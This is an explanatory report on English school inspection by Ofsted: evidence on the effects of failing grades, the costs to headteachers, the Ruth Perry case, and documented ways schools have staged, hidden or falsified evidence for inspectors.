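A school under threat has good reason to raise its scores by any available means, so Hussain ran three checks for gaming. The first tested whether schools had kept weak pupils out of the tests. If they had, the pupils tested would have differed from the usual intake, and adjusting for their characteristics would have shrunk the gains. Hussain adjusted for age-7 scores, special educational needs, poverty, ethnicity, home language and several other characteristics, and the gains barely changed.

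He then checked whether teachers had concentrated on borderline pupils. The government's main target was the share of pupils reaching a standard called Level 4, so a school could look better by coaching those just below it and neglecting everyone else. No group of pupils appeared to lose out, and the weakest quarter gained most. These results don't rule out targeting, because around four in five pupils nationally reached Level 4 in those years, so many borderline pupils were among the weakest. In his 2011 article Hussain called the evidence on targeting "mixed".

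Finally, Hussain checked whether the gains lasted, since pupils tend to forget what they crammed for a test, and help from a teacher during the test leaves no lasting benefit. At age 14, three years after leaving primary school, the pupils were still 0.05 standard deviations ahead of the late group, about half of the original gain. This comparison works well because the late group's pupils moved on to secondary school within weeks of the failed inspection, so they had almost no time to benefit from any improvements. Some fading is normal even when teachers have no special reason to inflate scores, so the lost half was not necessarily fake, but the remaining 0.05 is the part most likely to be real learning.

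None of these checks could detect a school taking time from subjects that the national tests leave out.

Hussain also tested whether inspectors' grades contain information that test results do not. In a large national survey, 14-year-olds had reported how often their teachers kept order, set and marked homework, and made pupils work to their full ability, and parents had reported how satisfied they were with discipline, their child's progress and feedback from teachers. Inspectors did not see these answers. Hussain compared schools with similar test results, intakes and previous grades, and found that a grade two steps higher, such as outstanding instead of satisfactory, was associated with pupil reports that were 0.21 standard deviations better and parental satisfaction that was 0.17 higher. A rise of 50 percentiles in test scores was associated with pupil reports only 0.15 better and no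 clear rise in parental satisfaction. So inspectors were not just copying the exam data, although 0.21 standard deviations is a small difference compared with how much pupils' answers vary.

### Just above and just below the failing line

Secondary schools take longer to respond, because GCSE courses last two years and are hard to change halfway through. Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, used a regression discontinuity design, comparing secondary schools that only just failed an inspection with those that only just passed. Schools so close to the line should be nearly identical, and which side they land on depends largely on the inspector's judgement. The verdict is therefore close to random, so if the failed schools do better afterwards, failing is the likely reason.

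Ofsted did not give schools a numerical score, so Allen and Burgess constructed one. Inspectors graded between 19 and 65 aspects of each school, depending on the year. The economists calculated the proportion of aspects each school had failed and the proportion graded merely satisfactory, then estimated how strongly each predicted an overall fail. In 2008, for example, the weights were 2.23 for the proportion failed and 0.07 for the proportion satisfactory. Their preferred sample was the 200 best failing schools and the 200 worst passing ones.

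From the year before the inspection to two years after it, results rose by 0.10 standard deviations more at schools that just failed than at those that just passed (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.15). That is equivalent to one extra grade in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects. The gain was roughly half as large after one year and lasted into the third and fourth years. Results also rose in maths and, by less, in English. Every pupil must take both, so schools had not simply moved pupils to easier courses.

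The true effect may be smaller. School results typically fall for two or three years before an inspection, so measuring improvement from the year before the visit can exaggerate the gain. When Allen and Burgess compared schools with their own average over many years, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.06. A standard analysis would also adjust for the score that determines how close each school is to the pass mark. With that adjustment, the margin of error in their main method grew about fivefold, and they could no longer rule out an effect of zero. They argue that the adjustment is unnecessary because they already compare each school with its own past. To support their method, they repeated the analysis with a false pass mark and with a false inspection date, and found no effect either time, as they should have.

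These schools received a "notice to improve", the milder of the two fail categories. It brought no extra money and no restrictions, only a monitoring visit after six to eight months and a new inspection after about a year. The study therefore comes closer than Hussain's to isolating the effect of a public fail, though the schools were also told privately to improve. Allen and Burgess saw no sign that failing had a stronger effect in areas where no other school had failed, as might be expected if shame were the main cause. They warn against applying their results to schools with more serious problems, where inspectors doubt that the leaders can cope.

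In secondary schools the weakest pupils gained least, the reverse of what Hussain found in primaries. The government's targets could explain both results. Many weak 11-year-olds could reach Level 4, but many weak 16-year-olds could not get five GCSEs at grade C or above, so schools focused on the targets had more reason to help weak pupils in primaries than in secondaries. But the ablest secondary pupils, who were likely to meet the GCSE target anyway, also gained, which suggests that teaching improved more generally. Five years of missed learning may also be harder to make up at 16 than at 11.

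A public fail could also start a decline if the school loses funding as parents leave and experience as teachers leave. Allen and Burgess found that schools that just failed took in about five fewer new pupils a year, out of a typical intake of 180, which could easily be chance. They found no change in the new pupils' ability or poverty. But according to the research review in *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* (2024), Munoz-Chereau and colleagues (2022) found that a low grade can lead to a more disadvantaged intake and higher staff turnover. Both findings could be right if a narrow fail prompts a school to improve, while a very bad grade, or a run of them, does lasting damage.

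### What about schools that pass?

Most schools do not fail, and the evidence that inspection benefits them is weak. *The cost of regulation in education* (2004), by the economist Leslie Rosenthal, found that secondary schools' exam results fell slightly in the year of an inspection, with no later gain to offset the fall. A small fall is plausible, because an inspection takes up staff time that would otherwise go to pupils. Today's two-day visits may do less harm than those before 2005, when large teams stayed for a week and schools at one time had more than two months' notice in which to worry and prepare. *Do OFSTED inspections of secondary schools make a difference to GCSE results?*, a study of more than 3,000 secondary schools inspected between 1992 and 1997, found slight improvements only in kinds of school whose results were already far above or below average.

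Good inspection grades can even have a downside. In *Parental Responses to Information About School Quality*, Greaves, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found that parents helped less at home after learning that their child's school was better than they had thought. Children whose families got the news early in the school year did worse in their GCSEs than those whose families got it later, even though the children themselves spent more time on schoolwork.

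If 6% of schools fail and each then gains 0.1 standard deviations, the average gain across all schools is 0.006 standard deviations. Most of the value of inspection, if it has much, must therefore come from schools that keep their standards up because they fear failing. Nobody has measured this effect in England, because Ofsted inspects every school and researchers have no uninspected schools to compare. In Germany, where researchers could make that comparison, teachers and leaders rated the quality of inspected and uninspected schools about the same. That is only a rough guide to England, because inspection carries lower stakes in some other countries.

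### The schools that Ofsted stopped visiting

Until about 2020, England exempted schools with an outstanding grade from routine inspections as a reward, and some went more than a decade without a full inspection. When inspectors returned, most of the schools they visited lost the grade. Much of this drop could have happened even if the schools had not got worse, so it does not show that schools decline without inspection.

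Some schools get the top grade, and others fail, because of luck on the day. In an invented example, 15 of 100 schools are truly outstanding. Inspectors recognise 70% of these and mistakenly give the top grade to 10% of the other 85, so about 19 schools are graded outstanding. If different inspectors visited those 19 a week later and made errors at the same rates, only about eight would keep the grade, even though no school had changed. Paired inspectors in Ofsted's 2017 study did sometimes disagree about whether a school might be outstanding.

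The first results were also likely to make the exempt schools look worse than they were as a group, because Ofsted began with those that had gone longest without an inspection and could visit others early if it had concerns. In addition, a school with the top grade can only keep it or be downgraded.

Ofsted had also changed its standards. Its 2019 framework gave less weight to exam results and more to how schools plan their curriculum, so a school could do exactly what had earned it the top grade in 2010 and no longer qualify. An opinion article in Schools Week, *Ofsted's framework is failing first and infant schools*, complained that nearly all of the 155 such schools inspected under the framework were staying at good, with little chance of becoming outstanding. Covid made comparisons even harder. John Camp, who runs a group of schools in London, argued that inspectors made no allowance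 for the pandemic when they downgraded one of his schools in 2021.

More outstanding schools later began to keep the grade. Schools Week's *More outstanding schools keep top Ofsted grade but why* reports that Ofsted saw "no clear reason" for this, but suggested that its 2023 events explaining the framework to these schools might have helped. If they did, the earlier downgrades were partly due to unfamiliarity with the new rules. Ofsted would have had to choose some outstanding schools at random and keep inspecting them throughout to separate these causes from real neglect.

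### What a low grade costs the people in charge

Inspection costs little compared with what England spends on schools, but it puts a heavier burden on headteachers. Allen and Burgess cite a 2010 estimate of £207 million, or 0.27% of the schools budget.

Ofsted only reports on schools. The government decides what happens next, and over time it has relied more heavily on the grades. Since 2006 ministers have been able to intervene in schools that Ofsted judged to be failing. In 2019 the education secretary stopped using exam results to trigger intervention. This was meant to relieve pressure on heads, but Freedman points out that it made inspections more important. From 2022 two "requires improvement" grades in a row could also lead to intervention. Ofsted itself warned that this might be damaging and encourage schools to look for quick fixes to avoid the second low grade.

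Grades also affect heads' careers. *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj, 2026) compared heads whose schools moved up or down a grade with heads whose schools kept the same grade. The overall grade had a substantial effect on heads' pay and on how many left state schools altogether, and a worse grade had a much larger effect than a better one. The leadership grade had a separate effect, so employers seem to look at more than the overall grade.

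Some of these departures may be good for pupils. Allen and Burgess saw signs that failed schools changed heads more often, and a new head may be one reason results improved. But inspectors' judgements vary, so some heads suffer because they got a harsher inspector. A system that punishes a fall in grade more than it rewards a rise also gives ambitious heads a reason to avoid difficult schools. Schools in poor areas, which most need good leaders, get more low grades. Freedman worries that the pressure also puts teachers off becoming heads.

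### Ruth Perry and the end of the overall grade

Ruth Perry was the head of Caversham Primary School in Reading, which had been graded outstanding since 2009. In November 2022, inspectors graded most of the school's work good but judged its leadership inadequate because of failings in safeguarding. Under the rules at the time, one inadequate area usually made the overall grade inadequate, and it did here. Perry took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. At the inquest that December, the coroner ruled that the inspection had probably contributed to the decline in her mental health and to her death, and recommended changes.

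Perry's family campaigned for reform, and many heads supported them. The two main headteachers' unions called for a pause in inspections until Ofsted had acted on the coroner's recommendations. Ofsted promised to give heads a hotline to its senior staff and to train inspectors to recognise distress.

Her case showed a flaw in the overall grade, which was the same for a school with good teaching and a fixable safeguarding problem as for one that was failing throughout. The head also had to wait weeks for the public to learn the grade. When the government abolished it, ministers argued that it gave parents too little information to justify such high stakes for schools.

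Freedman argued in 2023 that changing how Ofsted reports its findings would make only a marginal difference, because the pressure comes from the consequences of a bad result, including heads losing their jobs. The first year of report cards supports his view. In September 2026 the heads' union NAHT began a campaign to stop graded inspections and warned that the new framework posed a "risk to life", according to Tes' *Powell urged to halt ‘demoralising’ Ofsted inspections* (2026). Heads clearly still saw a problem after the overall grade was removed, though a union campaign does not measure how much stress they were under.

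### Who wants to keep inspection, and what may change

Many parents and school leaders see value in inspection. Freedman cites a 2021 YouGov poll in which 84% of parents who had read an inspection report found such reports valuable and 71% thought them reliable. In Ofsted's surveys of schools it had recently inspected, 83% of the leaders who replied agreed that the benefits of inspection outweighed any negative effects.

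Both figures are probably biased in Ofsted's favour. Ofsted commissioned the poll, and the 84% excludes parents who never read a report. Heads who had left after a bad inspection were unlikely to answer the survey, and those who stayed were answering to the body that would inspect them again. Even so, the 83% is hard to explain if nearly all heads consider inspection worthless. It is more consistent with a system in which most inspections go tolerably well and a few do great harm.

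Freedman gives reasons for keeping inspection that do not depend on these surveys. Parents have few other independent sources of information, and before 1992 some local authorities did little about weak schools. In 2023 a commission backed by the largest teachers' union proposed replacing visits with self-assessment by schools, but outsiders would then rely on the people with the most reason to be generous. Freedman recommends keeping inspections but making their consequences less severe, for instance by specifying exactly when the government will intervene.

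The current education secretary, Lucy Powell, seems to be moving in a similar direction. Roberts (2026), in *Is Ofsted on the brink and is there a way back?*, reported in October that she had asked Ofsted to go "back to the drawing board". On 4 November she told MPs that the consequences of inspections "need to change", according to Tes' *Powell* (2026). Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*, reported that the chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, said two weeks later that some reforms could come "really quickly" while others would probably wait until September 2027. In early December Powell was still working on the changes with Ofsted and the unions, and the government had not confirmed a timetable.

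## How do schools stage, hide and misreport for inspectors?

A headteacher whose job may depend on a two-day inspection has good reason to make it go well. They can do this honestly, by running a better school, or by gaming, which means any action that improves a grade without improving what the grade is meant to measure.

*Side effects of school inspection; motivations and contexts for strategic responses*, by Ehren, Jones and Perryman, uses a scheme from a 2007 review by De Wolf and Janssens that separates deliberate gaming from unintended drift. Staff who want to influence an inspection's result may forge records, keep weak pupils out of the exams that count, behave differently while inspectors are watching, or write policies that change nothing in the classroom. An inspectorate can catch and punish someone who forges records, but it has nobody to punish for drift, because drift is unintended.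 For example, if inspectors always ask about maths and rarely about music, teachers may give music a little less time each year and sincerely believe they are doing what the public wants.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a school is staging a performance or trying to comply. A school that rewrites all its lesson plans in one format before an inspection may be trying to look better than it is, or it may believe the rules require it.

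### Before the visit: early warnings, rehearsals and advisers

Schools get only about 22 hours' notice of an inspection, so an earlier warning is useful. After Ruth Perry's death, Murphy, who runs the academy trust Turner Schools, wrote in *Heads’ sharp practices to game Ofsted only raise the stakes* that some schools were analysing traffic to their websites to predict when inspectors would call. This presumably works because the lead inspector reads a school's website before telephoning, so a burst of visits to rarely visited pages, such as the safeguarding policy, may reveal the date.

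Murphy argues that an extra week's warning is too little time to improve a school but enough to stage an inspection, for example by arranging for disruptive pupils or weak teachers to be away, or by filling the corridors with leaders from other schools. If so, early warnings mainly help schools that want to mislead inspectors. Murphy gives no figures and names no school, so the article is evidence that the practice exists but not that it is common. Ofsted could cheaply avoid alerting schools through inspectors' visits to their websites by saving a copy of every school's website at regular intervals for inspectors to read instead.

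Jane Perryman studied how a secondary school called Northgate prepared for an inspection. The school had recently come out of special measures and, under the 2003 rules, had eight weeks' notice. It set aside a training day for departments to write lesson plans together. Inspectors had asked for the work of six pupils in each year group, including two low achievers, so departments looked for low achievers whose books were not too bad. Staff also rehearsed the daily morning briefing. When 13 inspectors came to watch it, staff read out football scores and news of a theatre trip, most of which everyone had heard the week before.

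A governor with Ofsted experience coached the senior managers on their self-evaluation, the document that inspectors used to plan the visit. The governor advised them to list strengths without overplaying them and to present weaknesses with plans for fixing them. Perryman points out that a school that successfully hides a serious problem will not get help with it.

Much of this would be harder today, because schools get only a day's notice and don't have to hand over lesson plans. But they still draw up the list of pupils that inspectors choose from, and they can rehearse months ahead because they know roughly when to expect a visit.

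Schools can also still buy advice from former inspectors. Bokhove's *This evidence must inform the inquiry into Ofsted's reliability* cites a remark by Martyn Oliver, now the chief inspector, that academy trusts quite often advertise for former HMIs (His Majesty's Inspectors). Hiring one is not in itself gaming, because a former inspector may help a trust to teach better as well as to look better.

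### During the visit: safe lessons and missing people

Several studies reviewed by Ehren and colleagues found that teachers prepare more than usual for lessons that inspectors may watch. They also choose safer lessons, in which the teacher does most of the talking and the class has fewer chances to misbehave. Inspectors may therefore see teaching that is better organised than normal but also duller, so staging does not always make a school look better.

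In a 1999 survey by Fitz-Gibbon and Stephenson-Forster, 81% of headteachers said that inspectors had not seen the school as it normally is. In a 1996 survey by Brimblecombe and colleagues, a third of teachers suggested that the inspector had not seen a typical lesson. Both can be true, because a school can tidy its corridors and rewrite its policies while most lessons go ahead much as usual. Neither figure measures deception, since nervous teachers and unusually quiet children also make a school different from normal, and some heads may have meant that inspectors saw their school at its worst.

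Both surveys date from the 1990s, when inspections were longer and schools had weeks of notice, so the percentages could well be lower now. Later surveys give little evidence either way, partly because they rely on heads admitting to misrepresentation, which few do.

Some schools go further and send some pupils off site. During Northgate's inspection week, about 20 of its most troublesome pupils were away, some at an outdoor activity centre and others on day trips with their mentors. These absences are hard to spot from attendance figures, because a pupil on a school trip counts as attending. The trips may also have done the pupils some good, so a school can offer an innocent explanation if an inspector asks.

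Schools can hide teachers as well. In an anonymous post on a Tes forum, a chemistry teacher described being asked at half past eight one evening to cover the next day's lessons at a struggling school in north London. Ofsted was inspecting, and the school's leaders had told a newly qualified science teacher to stay at home. They introduced the cover teacher to the inspectors as the acting head of science. The cover teacher told the inspectors the truth, and the leaders sent the teacher home. The school later went into special measures.

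In January 2012 Tes published more such stories, including accounts of schools that borrowed artwork from their neighbours and paid badly behaved pupils to play truant. Ofsted replied that it had heard of only a handful of possible cases in more than 5,500 inspections over the previous year, and that the claims were anonymous and unsubstantiated. That figure includes only reported cases, and successful deceptions are the least likely to be reported. Four days later the chief inspector, Michael Wilshaw, announced plans for inspections without notice, so that inspectors would see "schools as they really are". Most schools still get a phone call the day before an inspection.

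Hiding weak work takes less planning than hiding people. In *Schools can't game inspections, says Ofsted*, Belger reported in 2022 on a leaked message, apparently from an employee of Atam Academy in Essex, telling colleagues that a cupboard would be open for any exercise books they did not want inspectors to see. Someone passed the message to the inspectors, who downgraded the school from outstanding to requires improvement. The trust that ran the school began an investigation. Belger does not say how much the message affected the grade.

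### In the records: false dates and pupils off the roll

Inspectors use documents to check what a school did on the hundreds of days they were not there, so a forged record is more damaging than a staged lesson. The clearest recent case is at Abbey View School in Gloucestershire, which Ofsted inspected from 8 to 10 May 2024. The Teaching Regulation Agency's *Mr Dale Hills* (2025) sets out the facts, which the principal admitted.

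On the first evening of an inspection in May 2024, a school principal created risk assessments for three pupils and backdated them to June 2023, October 2023 and February 2024. He put an assistant principal's name on them, though that colleague had played no part. He gave them to the inspectors the next day. Two recorded reviews on 17 and 25 May 2024, which were still in the future. The inspectors doubted that the documents were genuine, and when they asked, the principal denied knowing anything about it. The file properties showed that he had created all three between 6.22pm and 7.22pm on 8 May. The school dismissed him that July, and in November 2025 a disciplinary panel found him guilty of unacceptable professional conduct.

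The inspectors did their job here, but the forger was careless. A forger who avoided future dates and prepared the files a month earlier might never have come before a panel, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy and last-minute attempts.

Punishment is also uncertain. Belger's *Headteacher ‘under a lot of stress’ avoids ban for dishonesty* describes a former head of Wapping High School in London who had backdated a risk assessment before an inspection. (She told Schools Week that it was a government monitoring visit, not an Ofsted one.) The panel did not ban her from teaching. The case in Tes' *Headteacher told colleague to falsify records of fire drills during Ofsted inspection* (2017) did not lead to a ban either. Both panels acknowledged the pressure of inspection, which the Abbey View principal also blamed. The stakes that give grades their force therefore also give heads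 a motive to forge the evidence behind them.

Off-rolling means removing pupils from a school's register in the school's interest rather than their own. It can raise the school's exam averages because those pupils' results no longer count towards them. If a year group of 180 pupils would average 46 points on Attainment 8, and the school removes six who would average 10, the other 174 average about 47.2. The school appears to have improved by more than a point, although no pupil has learned more.

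Schools Week reported that a former principal of Samuel Ward Academy in Suffolk admitted telling staff to off-roll low-achieving pupils before the 2015 and 2016 school censuses, to help keep the school's outstanding grade. He had taken part in meetings every half-term to choose the pupils. Off-rolled children can permanently lose their school place, unlike those sent on a day trip during inspection week.

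Ofsted told inspectors in 2017 to check for off-rolling, and a school must now have a list of removed pupils, with reasons, ready on the first morning of an inspection. The check works only if the reasons are true, and a school can record that a family chose to educate a child at home while leaving out that staff urged them to do it.

No one knows how often schools mislead inspectors in these ways. Researchers can sometimes estimate cheating in tests from the answers, but a well-staged visit leaves no comparable evidence. Jacob and Levitt found test cheating in 4% to 5% of the American classrooms they studied each year.

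### Holland Park School

Holland Park is a comprehensive in west London that the press once called the "socialist Eton". Ofsted graded it outstanding in 2011 and 2014. Booth's *‘Why were we ignored?’ ask Holland Park whistleblowers* reports that a group of former teachers warned Ofsted about the school in 2019. Inspectors arrived without notice in January 2020 to look into concerns about leadership, safeguarding and pupils' development.

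Belger's *Holland Park rated ‘inadequate’ as Ofsted slams behaviour and ‘disharmony’* reports that inspectors had earlier praised the leaders' "sense of social justice", pupils' behaviour, mental health support and safeguarding. Their report also said staff respected their leaders' professionalism and empathy. The school kept its outstanding grade at the time.

In the summer of 2021, former staff and pupils took their complaints to the press. New governors took over that September, the headteacher retired early, and the governors commissioned an independent investigation, to which more than 100 people gave evidence. The full report ran to 554 pages, but the school published only a three-page summary to protect witnesses. Dickens reports in *Holland Park probe reveals pupil humiliation, racism and Ofsted misled* that the investigation found every complaint true on the balance of probabilities.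 The complaints went back as far as 2004 and included public humiliation of pupils, bullying of staff, racism and safeguarding failures.

The investigation also found that the school had misled inspectors in 2020. The school held back questionnaires that staff had completed for Ofsted, and some senior leaders had some of them destroyed, according to ITV News' *Damning report finds 'culture of bullying, fear and favouritism' at Holland Park* (2022). Leaders had certain pupils taken off site during the inspection or told them to stay at home. One former teacher said they had told the government about the problem with the questionnaires, but that "nothing was done".

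Ofsted stood by its 2020 judgement even after the findings came out in May 2022. It said that the inspectors had examined a wide range of evidence, including letters from teachers who had left. It had already reinspected the school in April, and in June it graded the school inadequate.

Ofsted's reasons for the new grade imply that the school was good in 2020 and then got worse, not that the old grade was wrong. The Department for Education's *Termination Warning Notice to the Members and Trustees of Holland Park School* (2022) lists those reasons. Ofsted found that turmoil among leaders and governors had destabilised the school and that most aspects of school life, especially behaviour, had declined substantially since the previous inspection. It also criticised leaders for concentrating too much on getting pupils through GCSEs early.

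Both things may have happened. A real decline after 2021 is plausible, because the new governors had stopped the old methods of discipline and staff and pupils did not know what would replace them. But much of the bullying and humiliation that the investigation described had gone on for years before the 2020 visit, so a later decline cannot explain why inspectors missed it.

Some parents also distrusted the 2022 grade because the governors wanted the school to join United Learning, England's largest academy trust, against strong opposition, and an inadequate grade allowed officials to order a transfer. Holland Park School Parent Collective's *The Strange Case of Ofsted & HPS*, an article by former inspector James Whiting, lists features of the inspection that he considered unusual. All the inspectors were HMIs, who are Ofsted's own employees, two of them returned for two extra days, and the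 official responsible for such transfers had been in touch with the team. None of this shows that anyone rigged the grade, and a school in open conflict is an obvious candidate for a quick visit by experienced staff. But HMIs tend to grade secondary schools more harshly than contracted inspectors do, so part of the fall from outstanding to inadequate could reflect who did the grading.

### Could a school fool every source of evidence?

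Ofsted responds to such cases by saying that inspectors draw on too many sources, from lessons to parents' comments, for a school to control them all. Inspectors check whether pupils' knowledge matches the school's account, and if a school has sent pupils home, they ask which pupils and why. An Ofsted spokesperson told Belger in 2022 that it would be "impossible" to game all of this.

The leaders of Holland Park only had to weaken the sources most likely to contradict them, not manipulate all the evidence. Someone destroyed questionnaires, some pupils were not there to talk to inspectors, and staff who feared their managers had reason to be careful in interviews. Checking many sources protects an inspector if the sources' errors are independent. The same few leaders could influence these three, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

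The leaders could not control the letters that former teachers sent to Ofsted. If the investigation was right, those letters were broadly accurate, but the inspectors weighed them against what they saw and heard in the school and believed the school. That is a natural mistake, since former employees can hold grudges and inspectors can see a calm corridor for themselves. Removing the notice period did not prevent this mistake, although it should have prevented elaborate rehearsals.

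The case is limited evidence because the public cannot see how many questionnaires went missing or how many pupils stayed away, and the governors who commissioned the investigation were in dispute with some of the established staff. Even so, it suggests some simple checks. Ofsted could collect answers directly from staff, rather than through the school, and compare the number of replies with the number of staff. It could also ring the families of a random sample of absent pupils.

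Insiders also did more than the range of evidence to expose deception in other known cases. Someone leaked the message about the cupboard at Atam Academy, and the borrowed chemist confessed on the spot. Of the deceptions described here, only the Abbey View forgeries clearly came to light because inspectors noticed something wrong themselves.

### Schools with an inspector on the staff

A school can learn what inspectors look for, without deceiving anyone, by employing one. Ofsted uses unpublished materials to train its contracted inspectors, many of whom also work in schools. In *Do Schools That Employ an Inspector Get Better Inspection Grades?*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2024) tested whether employing an inspector benefits a school.

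Getting the data took a legal fight. Schools Week asked Ofsted where its contracted inspectors worked, and Ofsted refused until the Information Commissioner's Office ordered it to answer. The researchers matched the list, which dated from October 2022, with inspections in the 2022/23 school year. Of 6,133 inspections, 150 were of schools that employed an inspector. The grades differed widely, as the researchers' summary for FFT Education Datalab shows:

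| Overall grade | Schools employing an inspector | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 20% | 7% |
| Good | 72% | 69% |
| Requires improvement or inadequate | 8% | 24% |

Schools that employed inspectors included a disproportionate number of grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and of schools previously graded outstanding. Controlling for these differences and for exam results, absence and deprivation removed most of the gap in outstanding grades. But 82% of the schools with an inspector were graded good, against 70% of comparable schools, according to Schools Week's *Ofsted: ‘Insider knowledge’ helps schools get better grades*. Since the two groups had similar shares of outstanding grades after these controls, most of that 12-point difference must come from schools that avoided a grade below good.

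In short inspections of good schools, those with an inspector were also more than twice as likely to be told that they might be improving towards outstanding. The group has only 150 schools, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. At most 12 of them fell below good, whereas up to 36 would have done so at the same rate as other schools. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

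The researchers offer four explanations:

- **Better leadership.** Inspecting other schools may be excellent training, and leaders may use what they learn to improve their own.
- **Inside knowledge.** Leaders may learn what impresses inspectors and arrange for them to see it, without the school getting any better.
- **Selection.** Ofsted may recruit people who were already running better schools.
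- **Favour.** Inspectors work in regional teams, so the person who inspects a school may know the inspector who works there.

They consider favouritism the least likely explanation and selection also unlikely, because the advantage remained among schools with similar past results, absence rates and grades. Those controls would not capture good management that doesn't show up in a school's data, so selection deserves more weight than they give it.

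Their evidence against better leadership is that parents did not rate these schools more highly. In schools with an inspector, 83% of parents would recommend the school, almost the same as elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because parental satisfaction rises only slightly with a school's grade. On Hussain's figures, moving 12% of schools up one grade would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.01 standard deviations, even if those schools had really improved. A survey of parents at 150 schools could not reliably detect a change that small.

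Ofsted objected that the study had not shown that employing an inspector causes better grades. That is correct, but Ofsted could test whether it does. The researchers suggested sending teams from other regions to inspect these schools. If the advantage then vanished, favouritism would be the likely cause. Ofsted could also publish its training materials and see whether other schools caught up. If they did, that would suggest the advantage comes from what inspectors learn in training, rather than from better schools being more likely to employ inspectors. Ofsted declined to publish the materials, saying they are incomplete without the rest of the training.

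The study may underestimate the value of inside knowledge. Schools Week reported that eleven regional directors or headteachers at United Learning, which then had 83 schools, also worked as inspectors. The trust said inspecting helps its staff see practice elsewhere and look critically at what works. These staff can pass on what they learn to schools in the trust that employ no inspector, and the study counted such schools in the comparison group. If the knowledge improves those schools' grades too, the measured gap between the two groups will be smaller than the true advantage.

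## How does an inspection framework change what schools do all year?

Teaching to the framework is an unintended shift in a school's everyday work towards what inspectors look at and away from what they do not, such as when music loses time to maths. Staging affects about two school days in every 760, while this shift can affect all the others. Inspectors then see the school as it really is, but inspection has already changed it.

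Two laws from the 1970s describe the problem. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. A year later the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

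Goodhart's law is about measures becoming less informative, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the thing measured. If schools learn to write better policies for inspectors, grades become less informative for parents, but pupils may be no worse off. When schools drop music, pupils lose part of their education, even if the grades still rank schools correctly.

Ehren and colleagues describe several forms of this drift. Schools narrow the curriculum to the subjects that count. They produce paperwork for its own sake, for instance running a self-evaluation survey because inspectors check for one, then ignoring the answers. Teachers avoid new methods because the framework gives no credit for them. Schools may also grow more alike if they all work from the same document.

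### What heads in seven countries reported

Goodhart and Campbell described tendencies but did not say how strong they are. *The unintended consequences of school inspection* (Jones, Tymms and colleagues, 2017) is the best attempt to measure them in school inspection. It reports a 2011 survey of heads in seven European countries, 1,122 of whom said how far they agreed with each of five statements about inspection.

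The researchers also sorted the countries by how much pressure inspection put on schools. In England, a bad result could cost a school pupils or, in extreme cases, close it. Ireland banned league tables and attached no sanctions to inspections, though it published the reports. Swiss heads felt little pressure at all. These are the percentages of heads who agreed or strongly agreed:

| Country (pressure) | Inspection narrowed our curriculum and teaching | Inspection refocused them | Preparation is mainly paperwork | I discourage methods that don't fit inspectors' criteria | Our data made the school look better than it is |
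|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (high) | 51 | 65 | 52 | 15 | 15 |
| England (high) | 40 | 60 | 46 | 9 | 10 |
| Sweden (medium) | 9 | 32 | 79 | 12 | 2 |
| Ireland (medium) | 12 | 34 | 37 | 4 | 14 |
| Czech Republic (medium) | 19 | 7 | 84 | 7 | 2 |
| Switzerland (low) | 5 | 10 | 70 | 34 | 8 |
| Austria, one state (low) | 2 | 10 | 46 | 4 | 7 |
| All countries | 15 | 31 | 58 | 10 | 7 |

Narrowing and refocusing are clearly more common where schools are under more pressure. Around half of heads reported them in England and the Netherlands, against 10% or fewer in Switzerland and Austria. (The Czech figure of 19% for narrowing is incompatible with the average and spread reported for that country, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.) Refocusing may be an intended effect, though, since governments pay for inspection to change schools, and a school that refocused on teaching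 children to read may have needed to.

The other three answers do not vary with pressure in the same way. Complaints about paperwork were most common in the Czech Republic and Sweden. Jones and colleagues think this is because Czech inspectors mostly check whether schools comply with regulations. Inspection can evidently create a lot of paperwork even when it puts little pressure on schools.

One head in ten admitted to discouraging teachers from trying methods that inspectors might not reward. The figure was highest by far in Switzerland, where pressure was low. Translation probably doesn't explain this, because the Swiss and Austrian teams worked together on the German version and only 4% of Austrian heads agreed. Without the 61 Swiss heads, agreement with this statement would also roughly rise with pressure.

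Only 7% admitted that their latest data flattered the school, which is best read as a minimum.

Jones and colleagues tested whether heads were being honest by asking teachers in England and the Netherlands whether their head discouraged new methods. In 80% of matched pairs, the head's and teacher's answers were within one point on the five-point scale. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because most heads chose "disagree" or something close to it. If teachers' answers were spread in a similar way, heads and teachers paired at random would also be that close perhaps three-quarters of the time.

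The response rates are a bigger weakness. Only 4% of the primary schools approached in Ireland and 4% of the secondary schools approached in the Netherlands took part. The Dutch figures come from 46 headteachers, so the 51% who reported narrowing could easily have been 37% or 65%. The English results are more reliable because, although only about one school in seven replied, those that did resembled the rest in exam results, inspection grades and pupils' backgrounds.

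Even perfect data from seven countries could show only an association. The two high-pressure countries also relied heavily on national tests, and Jones and colleagues deliberately counted tests and league tables as part of the inspection system. League tables probably explain some of the narrowing. In a 2002 survey that they cite, Wiggins and Tymms found more narrowing in English primary schools, whose test results the government published, than in Scottish ones, whose results stayed private. Jones and colleagues found little research on whether schools grow more alike, and their own survey didn't measure this directly.

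The survey also predates the short notice that English schools now get. The National Education Union's more recent *Impact of Ofsted on the Health & Wellbeing of School Staff* includes interviews with 24 school leaders, who described a culture of "compliance over curiosity" and said that short notice had replaced brief, intense build-ups with a constant low level of stress. A union branch paid for the research and participants were recruited through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common these views are. But the point about notice is plausible, because a head with 22 hours' warning can't put off worrying about Ofsted until the call comes, as one with eight weeks could. Short notice makes staging harder, but it may also increase the framework's influence on the rest of the year.

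### The computer qualification that a quarter of pupils took

Besides heads' opinions, there is evidence from what schools did when the rules changed. The clearest case involves the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a qualification in basic computer skills.

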